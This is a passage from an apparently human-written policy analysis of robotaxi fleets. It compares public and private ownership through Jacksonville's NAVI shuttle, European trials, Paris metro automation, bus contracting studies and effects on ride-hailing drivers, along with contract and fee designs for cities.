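The authority plans to pause the service on 1 January 2027 and expects to save about $487,000 a month, according to a News4Jax report quoted in thelakelander's forum thread *Let's Get Back to the Basics at JTA* (2026). If that is roughly what NAVI costs to run, each ride in the first year cost about $380, the price of about 19 average Waymo rides in San Francisco. Jacksonville Today (2025) reported an official forecast of 280 passengers a day by 2035, at which each ride would still have cost about $57. A spokesman called the forecast conservative because it left out the planned extensions of the route.

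By September 2026 the authority had to cut $39 million from its budget. It has since laid off nearly 200 people and announced that it will close its monorail, at least temporarily. Ennis Davis, a local planner, told Wilson that without NAVI there would have been plenty of money to keep the monorail and the staff. That is only partly convincing, because the $39.5 million of local money was a one-time expense, and a budget gap can recur every year. But the authority had planned to spend another $247 million expanding the network, and its interim head now says "everything is on the table", according to Jacksonville Today's *JTA* (2026).

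The authority's ridership figures have also been questioned. Local journalists found in November 2025 that it was paying employees to ride the vans. The authority said the employees were "ambassadors" who helped passengers get used to the service. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general demanded the authority's financial records, and in November prosecutors issued a criminal subpoena for ridership numbers linked to state grants (Action News Jax's *State Attorney’s Office subpoenas JTA ridership numbers tied to state grant money*, 2026). A subpoena doesn't prove wrongdoing, but a public operator whose grants depend on ridership has the same incentive to exaggerate ridership as a private one.

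NAVI's poor results are weaker evidence about a public door-to-door robotaxi service, because a van with an attendant on a short fixed route saves no labour and goes to few places, whoever owns it. Public ownership probably did help an unpromising idea get $65 million. Private companies have lost far more on driverless cars, as General Motors did with Cruise, but their investors bore the losses.

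### Public fleets in Europe and Asia

European cities have mostly started with a few cars. The table, based on Kunde's survey, shows the main projects as of summer 2026. Some of the planned steps may have happened since.

| Place | Public body | Vehicles | Technology | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg (ahoi project) | Bus company vhh.mobility | Up to 48, some with human drivers | – | Full mixed fleet planned by 2027 |
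| Berlin | City transport company BVG | 5 | MOIA | First passenger tests planned for early 2026 |
| Oslo | Regional transport authority Ruter | 6 | MOIA | Due to restart in summer 2026 |
| Furttal, near Zurich | Two cantons and the national railway SBB | 2, rising to 4 | WeRide | Test drives approved in November 2025 |
| Eastern Switzerland | Bus company PostAuto | About 25 planned | Baidu's Apollo Go | Regular service due by March 2027 |

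Berlin planned its first passenger tests with a safety driver on board. A planner visiting Hamburg, Oslo or Switzerland should ask whether anyone still sits at the wheel, since permission to test automated cars doesn't always include permission to remove the driver. The driver's wages would cancel much of the expected saving.

Passenger numbers are also small. Another trial, by Deutsche Bahn and the regional transport association around Darmstadt, had more than 3,500 registered test passengers in 2026. Passengers rated how safe they felt at 4.8 out of 5, but people who sign up for a trial are likely to be enthusiasts. Berlin's project could grow to more than 10,000 vehicles if it succeeds, but a city can't tell from five cars what a fleet 2,000 times as large would cost.

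The Swiss trials were deliberately placed in fairly rural areas, where commercial companies have less reason to go. Serving such areas is an advantage of public control. Publicly controlled fleets still depend on outside technology, however, and two of the three technology suppliers in the table are Chinese.

Singapore also commissions its service from private firms. In September 2025 its Land Transport Authority chose Grab and ComfortDelGro to run driverless shuttles in the district of Punggol, using technology from WeRide and Pony.ai. In Guangzhou, WeRide began a robotaxi venture in 2019 with Baiyun, a taxi company owned by the city's public transport group. Both arrangements may have changed since, but the Guangzhou venture shows that a state-owned taxi company can take part in a driverless service without owning the driving software.

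### When the public pays for Waymo rides

A transit agency can also subsidise rides in a privately owned fleet. Valley Metro, the agency for the Phoenix area, tried this with Waymo from September 2019 to March 2020. It already subsidised taxi, Uber and Lyft rides for people over 65 and people with disabilities, and let some of them take Waymo's cars for $3. Stopher, Magassy and colleagues (2021) evaluated the trial in *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand*.

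Among passengers who used both services, 70% strongly agreed that Waymo was safe, compared with 29% for the usual rides. They were also more satisfied with Waymo's waiting and travel times, and 59% said they were taking more subsidised trips than before.

The trial can't show how much of this came from the driverless cars. A 12-mile Waymo trip cost passengers $3, but the same trip by taxi cost them $11, because under the usual subsidy they paid $2 for each mile beyond eight. Participants also received rewards for riding in Waymo's cars. Only 51 people answered the first survey and 35 the second, so the 59% represents about 20 people at most. The researchers had planned a control group but recruited too few people, so their comparison group was nine people who never used Waymo.

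Everyone in the trial could walk, owned a compatible smartphone and lived in Waymo's territory, and every car had a safety operator. The results are encouraging for older people who can get into a car by themselves, but an agency can't judge from them whether it could replace its wheelchair service. The trial's technology is also out of date, since Waymo's cars in Phoenix now drive without an operator. An agency could repeat the trial today with a proper control group and the same fare for both kinds of ride.

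### Licences and the limits of state law

Many American cities can't license robotaxis. *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here*, a guide from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, divides cities into three groups by state law. Florida and Texas forbid cities to regulate robotaxis. California issues the permits itself. Washington and Illinois are still working out their rules and will probably give cities some authority. Congress has considered bills that would take power away from states as well as cities.

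Minneapolis is trying to regulate driverless fleets before its state does. In June 2026 several council members, supported by unions and ride-hailing drivers, announced a plan to require a business licence for these fleets (MinneapoliMedia, *Minneapolis Moves to Regulate Driverless Vehicles Before Waymo Arrives*, 2026). The details were not yet final. The drivers had recently won minimum pay from Uber and Lyft, which would help them little if robotaxis took their jobs.

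Minnesota's legislature had just ended its session without agreeing on statewide rules for driverless cars. Some versions of its bills would have banned local permits, fees and operating limits. If a later law does the same, it could void any Minneapolis licence. A city in this position might do better to start with conditions it can enforce by other means, such as the price of kerb space.

A New York state bill would make driverless cars legal and let New York City write its own rules for robotaxis, according to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in NYC*. Waymo's permit to test cars in the city with a driver behind the wheel expired in March 2026.

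State law usually restricts a city's power to regulate driverless services more than its power to buy them. Jacksonville's authority bought one even though Florida cities can't regulate them. A Texas city that can't require Waymo to serve a poor district could still invite Waymo and its rivals to bid for a contract to do so. The city would then pay for the service, whereas a licence condition would make the company pay, but a contract may be the only option available.

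### What to put in the contract

The service standard should state the longest acceptable wait for each district and time of day, with a separate standard for wheelchair users. The penalty for missing the standard has to be larger than the money the operator saves by missing it. The contract also needs to set a price for changes, so that the city can add a district without renegotiating everything.

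The city needs a record of every trip request, including refused ones, and of every empty mile. It should have the right to give these records to later bidders, with passengers' identities removed. An outside auditor should check the records, and Jacksonville's experience suggests doing this even when the operator is public.

The city should set the fare, or a formula for it, before it chooses the operator. It should also decide who keeps the extra money if the cost of driverless cars falls sharply during the contract, as most forecasters expect. Otherwise, a five-year contract at today's prices could be very profitable for the operator by the final year.

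A buy-back clause lets the city take over the cars if the operator fails or leaves. With the four-year life assumed earlier, 200 cars that cost $100,000 each would have a book value of $10 million after two years. Without their driving software they could be worth much less, so the city should pay that price only if the right to use the software comes with them.

#### If the software supplier leaves

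Jacksonville faced this problem in late 2025, when Oxa decided to leave passenger transport and stop supporting NAVI's software at the end of the year. The authority's head said finding a replacement could take up to six months, during which people would have to drive the vans. He said the main contractor, Balfour Beatty, had to find and pay for the new software. Balfour Beatty replied that it had met its obligations and that software maintenance was the vehicle operator's job, according to Action News Jax's *Software issue could put the brakes on self-driving function of NAVI shuttles*.

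Balfour Beatty understood that the authority had found a solution, and the vans apparently kept driving themselves in 2026. But the software was due to expire again at the end of that year, and the authority gave this as one reason for its plans to change the service.

A contract should therefore name one company that has to replace the software, and require more notice than a replacement takes. If the switch takes six months, a year's notice would leave room for delay. The departing supplier should have to keep its software, maps and remote staff working until the notice period ends. Some contracts for ordinary software place a copy of the code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier closes down. That offers little protection for driving software, because a city would also need engineers who understand the code and a regulator willing to approve its use.

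NAVI could continue without its software only because every van had a steering wheel and someone to drive it. A fleet of Tesla's Cybercabs or Zoox's vehicles, which have no steering wheels, would have to stop. A city that depends on such a fleet could ask a second supplier to run a tenth of the service from the start. This would cost more, but if the first supplier failed, the city would already have another company familiar with its streets.

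## What ownership changes for workers, riders and public money

Removing the driver makes a ride cheaper to provide, whoever owns the car. The owner can keep the saving as profit or pass some of it on through lower fares, better service, higher pay for the remaining staff or payments to the city. Supporters of public fleets expect a public owner to share the saving more widely.

A fair test would take similar cities, have public owners automate a service in half of them and private owners in the other half, and then compare what happened to jobs, pay, fares and service:

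*effect of ownership = change under public owners − change under private owners*

None of the robotaxi studies described above makes this comparison, and public driverless fleets are still too small to allow one.

Other public services offer some evidence, but the effect of ownership is hard to separate from the effects of what usually comes with it. Public transport workers are more likely to belong to a union. A transport authority may set the fares for both public and private operators. A growing network can find new work for its drivers, which a shrinking one can't. If a public operator automates a service and keeps all its staff, any of these could be the reason.

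### How Paris removed its metro drivers

The closest evidence comes from driverless metros. RATP, the state-owned company that runs the Paris metro, opened Line 14 without drivers in 1998. It then converted two old lines while they kept carrying passengers, Line 1 by the end of 2012 and Line 4 by December 2023.

Line 1 had about 250 drivers before its conversion, according to Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1*. RATP began talks with the unions in 2007, four years before the first driverless train carried passengers. Drivers could move to another line, stay until the conversion was complete and then retire, or retrain for a more senior job in the control centre or the stations. Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), a progress report from the line's managers, mentions three agreements with the unions and two amendments, and lists 58 new supervisors and line assistants, who help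 when something goes wrong. If those were the only new posts, the line lost about 190 jobs.

RATP could keep these 250 drivers because it had plenty of other work for them. They were only 1.4% of the 17,754 people who drove its buses, trams and trains in 2012. By 2018 it had 19,723 drivers, and its total staff had grown from 44,016 to 46,064, according to *La gestion des ressources humaines de l'EPIC RATP* (2020), a report by the Cour des comptes, the French audit court. The court attributes the growth to additional service, which added more jobs than the company lost through significant cuts elsewhere. A disproportionate share of those cuts fell on the metro department.

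The labour agreement and the growing network explain the drivers' good treatment at least as well as public ownership does. A private company with the same unions and as many vacancies might have signed the same deal. Jacksonville's transport authority is also public, but it laid off nearly 200 people in 2026 when its money ran out.

#### What the conversion saved

Wages were a small part of the benefit. RATP's average cost per employee was about €58,600 in 2018, so 190 fewer posts would save about €11 million a year. Line 1's conversion cost €600 million, with €400 million spent on new trains and €200 million on the control system, communications and platform doors. Even without interest, the labour saving would take about 18 years to repay that €200 million. The saving is less than seven cents for each of the line's roughly 170 million passengers a year.

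A taxi driver's wages are spread over one or two passengers, rather than the hundreds a metro driver carries. Automating taxis could therefore save owners, and cost drivers, far more money per ride than automating metros.

Paris gained more from running trains closer together. Rail Engineer reported a gap of 105 seconds between trains during Line 1's conversion and forecast 85 seconds once all the new trains were running, which would increase service from 34 trains an hour to 42. Community of Metros' *Improving service through automation in Paris* also forecast that trains would run 4% faster, so the line would need fewer of them to maintain the same frequency. The operator can also change the number of trains quickly. When a failure stopped another line one evening in January 2012, Line 1 ran 32 trains instead of the planned 16.

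An operator doesn't always use the extra capacity. Line 4 can also run a train every 85 seconds, but in early 2024 it ran one every 105 seconds at peak times, according to Railway Gazette. The regional transport authority paid the entire €480 million cost of that conversion, according to RATP's *La ligne 4 automatisée entre dans une nouvelle ère* (2024), so the public paid for the automation as well as benefiting from it.

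#### Who received the savings

In 2014 RATP's head, Pierre Mongin, told a parliamentary committee how the company divided its productivity gains, recorded as €300 million a year since 2008 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2014). A third went to the transport authority, which spent it on additional service. RATP kept the rest, which helped it invest more while controlling its debt.

This is an example of a public company sharing savings by contract, but most of the money didn't come from driverless trains. RATP had also merged bus depots and cut purchasing costs. By the estimate above, savings on Line 1's drivers made up about 4% of the €300 million.

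Average pay for RATP staff who stayed in their jobs rose by 16.8% between 2012 and 2018, while prices rose by 4.5%. The audit court blames general pay rises, generous salary scales and a large number of bonuses. The court thinks RATP used some of these bonuses more to avoid disputes than to improve productivity. A public owner can share its gains with workers this way, but taxpayers and passengers then receive less.

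Automation also weakened the drivers' bargaining power. For a strike on 18 September 2025, RATP's *Cross-sector industrial action* (2025) forecast normal service on the three driverless lines. Every other metro line would run between a fifth and a half of its trains, and only for part of the day. Whoever owns the lines, that reliability benefits passengers and strengthens management's position in pay negotiations.

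Staff other than drivers can still strike. A manager of Paris Metro Line 14 told the École de Paris du management that it was a mistake to think that a driverless metro runs without staff or can't have strikes. A robotaxi fleet could also stop if its remote assistants or depot workers walked out.

Automation need not displace anyone if an operator is short of drivers. Jean Castex, who headed RATP in 2024, gave difficulty recruiting drivers as one reason to automate lines 7 and 8.

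### Driverless metros with private operators

Copenhagen's metro has never had drivers, so its automation displaced nobody. The Danish state and two city governments own it through the company Metroselskabet, but the law requires them to hire a private operator. The current operator, Metro Service, has more than 700 employees, including those who run the region's light rail. In 2024 the metro carried a record 126 million passengers, and 99% of departures went as planned, according to Tunneling World.

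The next contract to operate and maintain the Copenhagen Metro starts in September 2027 and is worth 17 billion kroner over 12 years, according to Metroselskabet's *KBH Metro Partner is the new operator of the Metro in Copenhagen*. At 2024's ridership, that is about 11 kroner (€1.50) per passenger. This shows that a public owner can buy a reliable driverless service from a contractor, but not whether a public operator would have charged less.

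RATP, the state-owned Paris operator, is one of the companies behind the winning bid, so Copenhagen's "private" operator will be partly public. RATP's *Métro automatique* (2026) also lists driverless lines in Sydney and Singapore that it runs or expects to run by 2035. Comparing staffing and pay on its lines in Paris with those it runs as a contractor abroad would show how much they depend on the contract and local labour rules rather than on the company.

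Such comparisons are rare because most metro owners run their own trains, as Metroselskabet's *The future operation and maintenance contract (O&M)* points out. Paris's bus network began moving to competing operators in November 2025, and its metro will follow in 2040, according to Piechaczyk's *Réponses au questionnaire*. If another company takes over Line 1 then, researchers could make another such comparison, between two operators running the same trains.

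Driverless technology doesn't determine the number of staff either. On London's Docklands Light Railway, an attendant on every train closes the doors. The Community of Metros, a group that compares metro systems, found that some operators keep attendants even on trains that could run without them, for example to help passengers. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015), a study of 23 lines, estimated that running trains without staff aboard could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%. The saving on wages also depended on whether the remaining employees earned more.

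A public owner could keep more staff than it needs, as some metros do. An attendant costs little per passenger on a train, but putting one in each robotaxi would cost about as much as employing a driver. A city fleet therefore couldn't protect many jobs this way without giving up most of the savings from going driverless.

### What happens when private companies run public buses

Most research on public and private operation concerns ordinary buses. When a public agency in the United States contracts out bus service, it usually keeps the buses and depots and sets the fares and timetable, while the contractor employs the drivers. These studies are therefore better evidence on who should employ the workers than on who should own the vehicles.

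Comparisons of public and private bus services mostly favour contractors on cost. According to ACCESS Magazine, the savings claimed in published studies range from 10% to 40%, and most analysts attribute them to lower labour costs and fewer union members. Reason Foundation's *Comparing Public and Private Bus Transit Services* found savings of 24% to 43% in the San Gabriel Valley, east of Los Angeles, with no evidence of worse service. Ridership under the contractors was 14% higher than had been forecast for the public operator. Reason favours privatisation and studied only one area, but its savings are close to the range other researchers report.

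Jerch, Kahn and Li (2016), in *Efficient Local Government Service Provision*, did more to separate the effect of contracting from other differences between cities, using data on 328 bus agencies from 1998 to 2011. Agencies with strong unions have higher costs and also contract out less, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers looked at close mayoral elections. Republican mayors contract out more bus service than Democrats do, and cities where a Republican narrowly won should otherwise resemble those where a Democrat narrowly won.

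By this method, contracting out all of an agency's service would cut its cost per mile by nearly 70%. That figure comes from the largest agency in each city and applies best to agencies whose decision to contract out depended on the mayor's party, so it is a poor forecast for any particular bus service. For the United States as a whole, the researchers estimate a smaller saving of 30% of bus operating costs, or $5.7 billion a year.

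The gap in costs can be large. In California, San Diego contracted out 63% of its bus service in 2012 and spent $7.09 per mile, while San Jose ran almost all its own buses and spent $12.63. San Jose's cost was 78% higher, although the paper reports 56%.

#### Lower pay or better use of time

A contractor can save money by paying drivers less, which moves money from drivers to taxpayers, or by scheduling them better, which reduces paid idle time. Many union contracts require eight-hour shifts, but buses are busiest in the morning and evening, so an agency may pay drivers who have nothing to drive at midday. Contractors can more easily hire part-time workers for the busy hours.

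Jerch and colleagues can't say how much of the saving comes from each source, because they had no data on what agencies or contractors paid their workers. They estimate the gain to society at $524 million a year or more, a lower bound that is less than a tenth of the cost saving. If most of the rest comes from lower pay, drivers lose roughly as much as taxpayers and passengers gain.

The published version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Privatize bus systems* (2017), projects that contracting would still add at least 26,000 transit jobs, because cheaper service would attract more passengers. An agency might use the savings to cut taxes rather than to lower fares or run more buses. Leland's *Reassessing Privatization Strategies 25 Years Later* cautions that cities need to check whether the expected gains appear over time, and suggests that results may depend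 on population density and the type of government.

These results apply only weakly to driverless cars, because automation removes most of the cost that contractors reduce. Labour makes up over 80% of the cost of running a bus, so a contractor that spends 30% less on labour cuts the total by about 24%. In the earlier estimate for Waymo's Ojai, cleaning, maintenance and remote staff make up 24% of the direct cost, even counting spare parts as labour, so the same 30% saving would cut the total by only 7%. A city would lose much less efficiency by running its own driverless fleet than by running its own buses, but it would also have far fewer jobs to protect.

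### What happens to ride-hailing drivers

Robotaxi companies don't employ the drivers they compete with, so they can't move them to other work. The best recent figures on those drivers' earnings come from Gridwise, a data vendor. Its *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the rest of the United States between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026.

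| Human-driven rides | Spring 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's fee per trip, five robotaxi cities | $2.61 | $2.25 |
| Platform's fee per trip, San Francisco | $3.10 | $1.64 |
| Median price to the rider, San Francisco | $16.95 | $16.95 |
| Bonuses per trip, five robotaxi cities | $0.50 | $1.43 |

Fees rose by 19% nationwide over the same period. In San Francisco, drivers earned 16% more per quarter, while passengers paid the same. Uber and Lyft, facing competition from Waymo, may have given up part of their own income to keep drivers. But Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these cities. Average earnings can also rise when people who drove only a few hours stop driving.

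In Los Angeles, the platforms' percentage fee fell by only 3%, compared with 46% in San Francisco, and Gridwise's earlier analysis showed drivers' hours and earnings falling. Drivers' experience in one robotaxi city is therefore a poor guide to what drivers in another will experience.

#### How many jobs are at risk in New York

New York has much more to lose than most cities. Vital City, a journal of urban policy, cites a 2024 survey by the city's taxi regulator in which 81% of drivers worked at least 32 hours a week and 80% had no other income. More than 80,000 people drive for ride-hailing apps in a given month. Uber and Lyft provide about three quarters of the city's 856,000 daily taxi and ride-hailing trips, or about eight a day per driver. A robotaxi that gave 16 rides a day, Waymo's current average, would do the work of two of these drivers.

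If robotaxis replaced 55% to 85% of these trips, as BCG expects in rich cities, they would do the work of 44,000 to 68,000 app drivers. Fewer drivers would lose work if cheaper fares brought in many new passengers, or if robotaxis increased demand for rides with human drivers, as they did on the Asian platform described earlier.

Depots can't employ most of these drivers. Cleaning, maintenance and remote help cost about $10,900 a year for each Ojai. If a worker costs $45,000 a year, that money would pay for at most one job for every four cars, which would do the work of eight drivers. Automating Line 1 of the Paris Metro created about twice as many new jobs per driver replaced, or roughly one for every four drivers.

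#### Waymo's $20 million offer

In late 2025 Waymo offered to set up a $20 million fund for displaced workers if New York State legalised robotaxis, according to a New York Times report that Vital City cites. New York City licenses about 180,000 drivers, so each would have received a single payment of about $111. If only the 80,000 active app drivers had qualified, each would have received $250, probably less than a full-time driver earns in two days.

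Revenue from a charge on each robotaxi ride would grow with the number of workers displaced. If robotaxis made a tenth of New York's taxi and ride-hailing trips, a $1 charge would raise about $31 million a year and exceed Waymo's offer within eight months.

Vital City proposes such a charge for app drivers, along with first refusal on the new depot and support jobs. Its main proposal is to require a medallion, the permit a yellow cab must have, for every robotaxi, and to have the city issue no new ones. Waymo would then have to buy or lease medallions from their current owners. A bill before the city council would do something similar.

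The plan would compensate only some drivers. Most app drivers have no medallion, and fleets and lenders now hold thousands of medallions, so Vital City wants owner-drivers to get priority. The plan would also limit the service. New York has about 13,500 yellow cabs, and the same number of robotaxis, each giving 16 rides a day, would cover a quarter of the city's current trips. Passengers would pay higher fares because of the shortage.

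### How a city can share the savings without running the fleet

A city can take part of the savings through a fee, a tax or a share of the company. The methods differ most in who bears the loss if the fleet doesn't make money. The table assumes a fleet of 1,000 cars, each giving 16 rides a day, and ignores any effect on the number of riders.

| Method | City receives per year if each ride loses $3 | If each ride earns $3 |
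|---|---|---|
| Fee of $1 per ride | $5.8 million | $5.8 million before the fee, less if the fleet shrinks |
| Tax of 25% on profit | nothing | $4.4 million |
| 10% shareholding, all profit paid out | nothing | $1.8 million |
| City owns the whole fleet | −$17.5 million | $17.5 million |

Only the fee would raise money at present, because the Alphabet division that contains Waymo is making large losses and has no profit to tax or pay out. A fee raises money from the first ride, but it also makes a loss-making operator more likely to leave.

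Passengers pay part of the fee. In the earlier example of a monopoly that charges $10 a ride, a $1 fee would raise the fare to $10.50. The city would collect $4,500 a day, and the firm's profit would fall by slightly more than that. Competing firms that charge no more than their costs would have to add the whole dollar to the fare.

A fixed yearly licence fee doesn't make the next ride more expensive to provide, so it gives the operator no reason to change the fare. In the same example, the city could charge the monopoly up to its entire profit of $9,000 a day. But a high fixed fee keeps out small competitors, so it suits a city that has already decided to have one operator.

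Public shares can spread the gains more widely, but only if the city gets them cheaply. A city that buys shares at the market price has already paid for the profits that investors expect. It gains if the company does better than expected, or if the company gives it shares in exchange for, say, depot land. Even if a city of a million people owned the whole fleet in the table and paid out all the profit, each resident would receive only $17.50 a year.

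### Whether ownership or competition decides who gains

Supporters of public ownership often assume that whoever owns the driverless vehicles keeps the savings. Economists who favour markets reply that competing owners have to cut their fares until passengers receive the savings. Suppose a ride with a human driver costs $16 to provide and sells for $16, and a driverless ride costs $10 to provide, including its share of the software.

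| Who runs the fleet | Fare | Riders save | Private owner gains | City gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One private firm that only has to match human drivers | $16 | nothing | $6 | nothing |
| Private firms that compete on price | $10 | $6 | nothing | nothing |
| The same firms with a $2 fee per ride | $12 | $4 | nothing | $2 |
| City, keeping the old fare | $16 | nothing | nothing | $6 |
| City, charging what the ride costs | $10 | $6 | nothing | nothing |

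Passengers do equally well with strong private competition and with a city fleet that sets fares to cover its costs. Ownership matters most when competition is weak, because a city can choose to lower fares, while a private monopoly has little reason to. The table assumes that a city fleet costs no more to run than a private one, which Jacksonville's experience makes doubtful. Drivers who lose their work receive nothing in every row of the table, unless the city or the company decides to pay them.

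New York's taxi medallions show that a scarce permit to operate a cab can be worth much more than the cab. While the city limited the number of cabs, a medallion sold for over $1 million. After Uber and Lyft arrived, the price fell below $200,000, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy one were left with debts they couldn't pay. Their cabs worked as well as before, but they had lost the income that came from limited competition.

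Competition from robotaxis hasn't yet lowered fares. In San Francisco, Waymo's average fares are no lower than Uber's or Lyft's, which haven't fallen. This is only weak evidence against the market argument, because Waymo's development costs still exceed what it saves on drivers, and the city has no second large robotaxi fleet. Even two competing firms may keep part of the saving, as they did in the Manhattan model described earlier.

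A city that buys its own cars could also lose most of the savings to its software supplier. In the example, a city fleet saves $6 on each ride. If only one company can supply the driving software, it could raise its licence fee by $5 a ride, and the city would still be $1 a ride better off than with human drivers. If two or three suppliers offered software that worked in the same cars, the city could bargain to keep much more of the savings.
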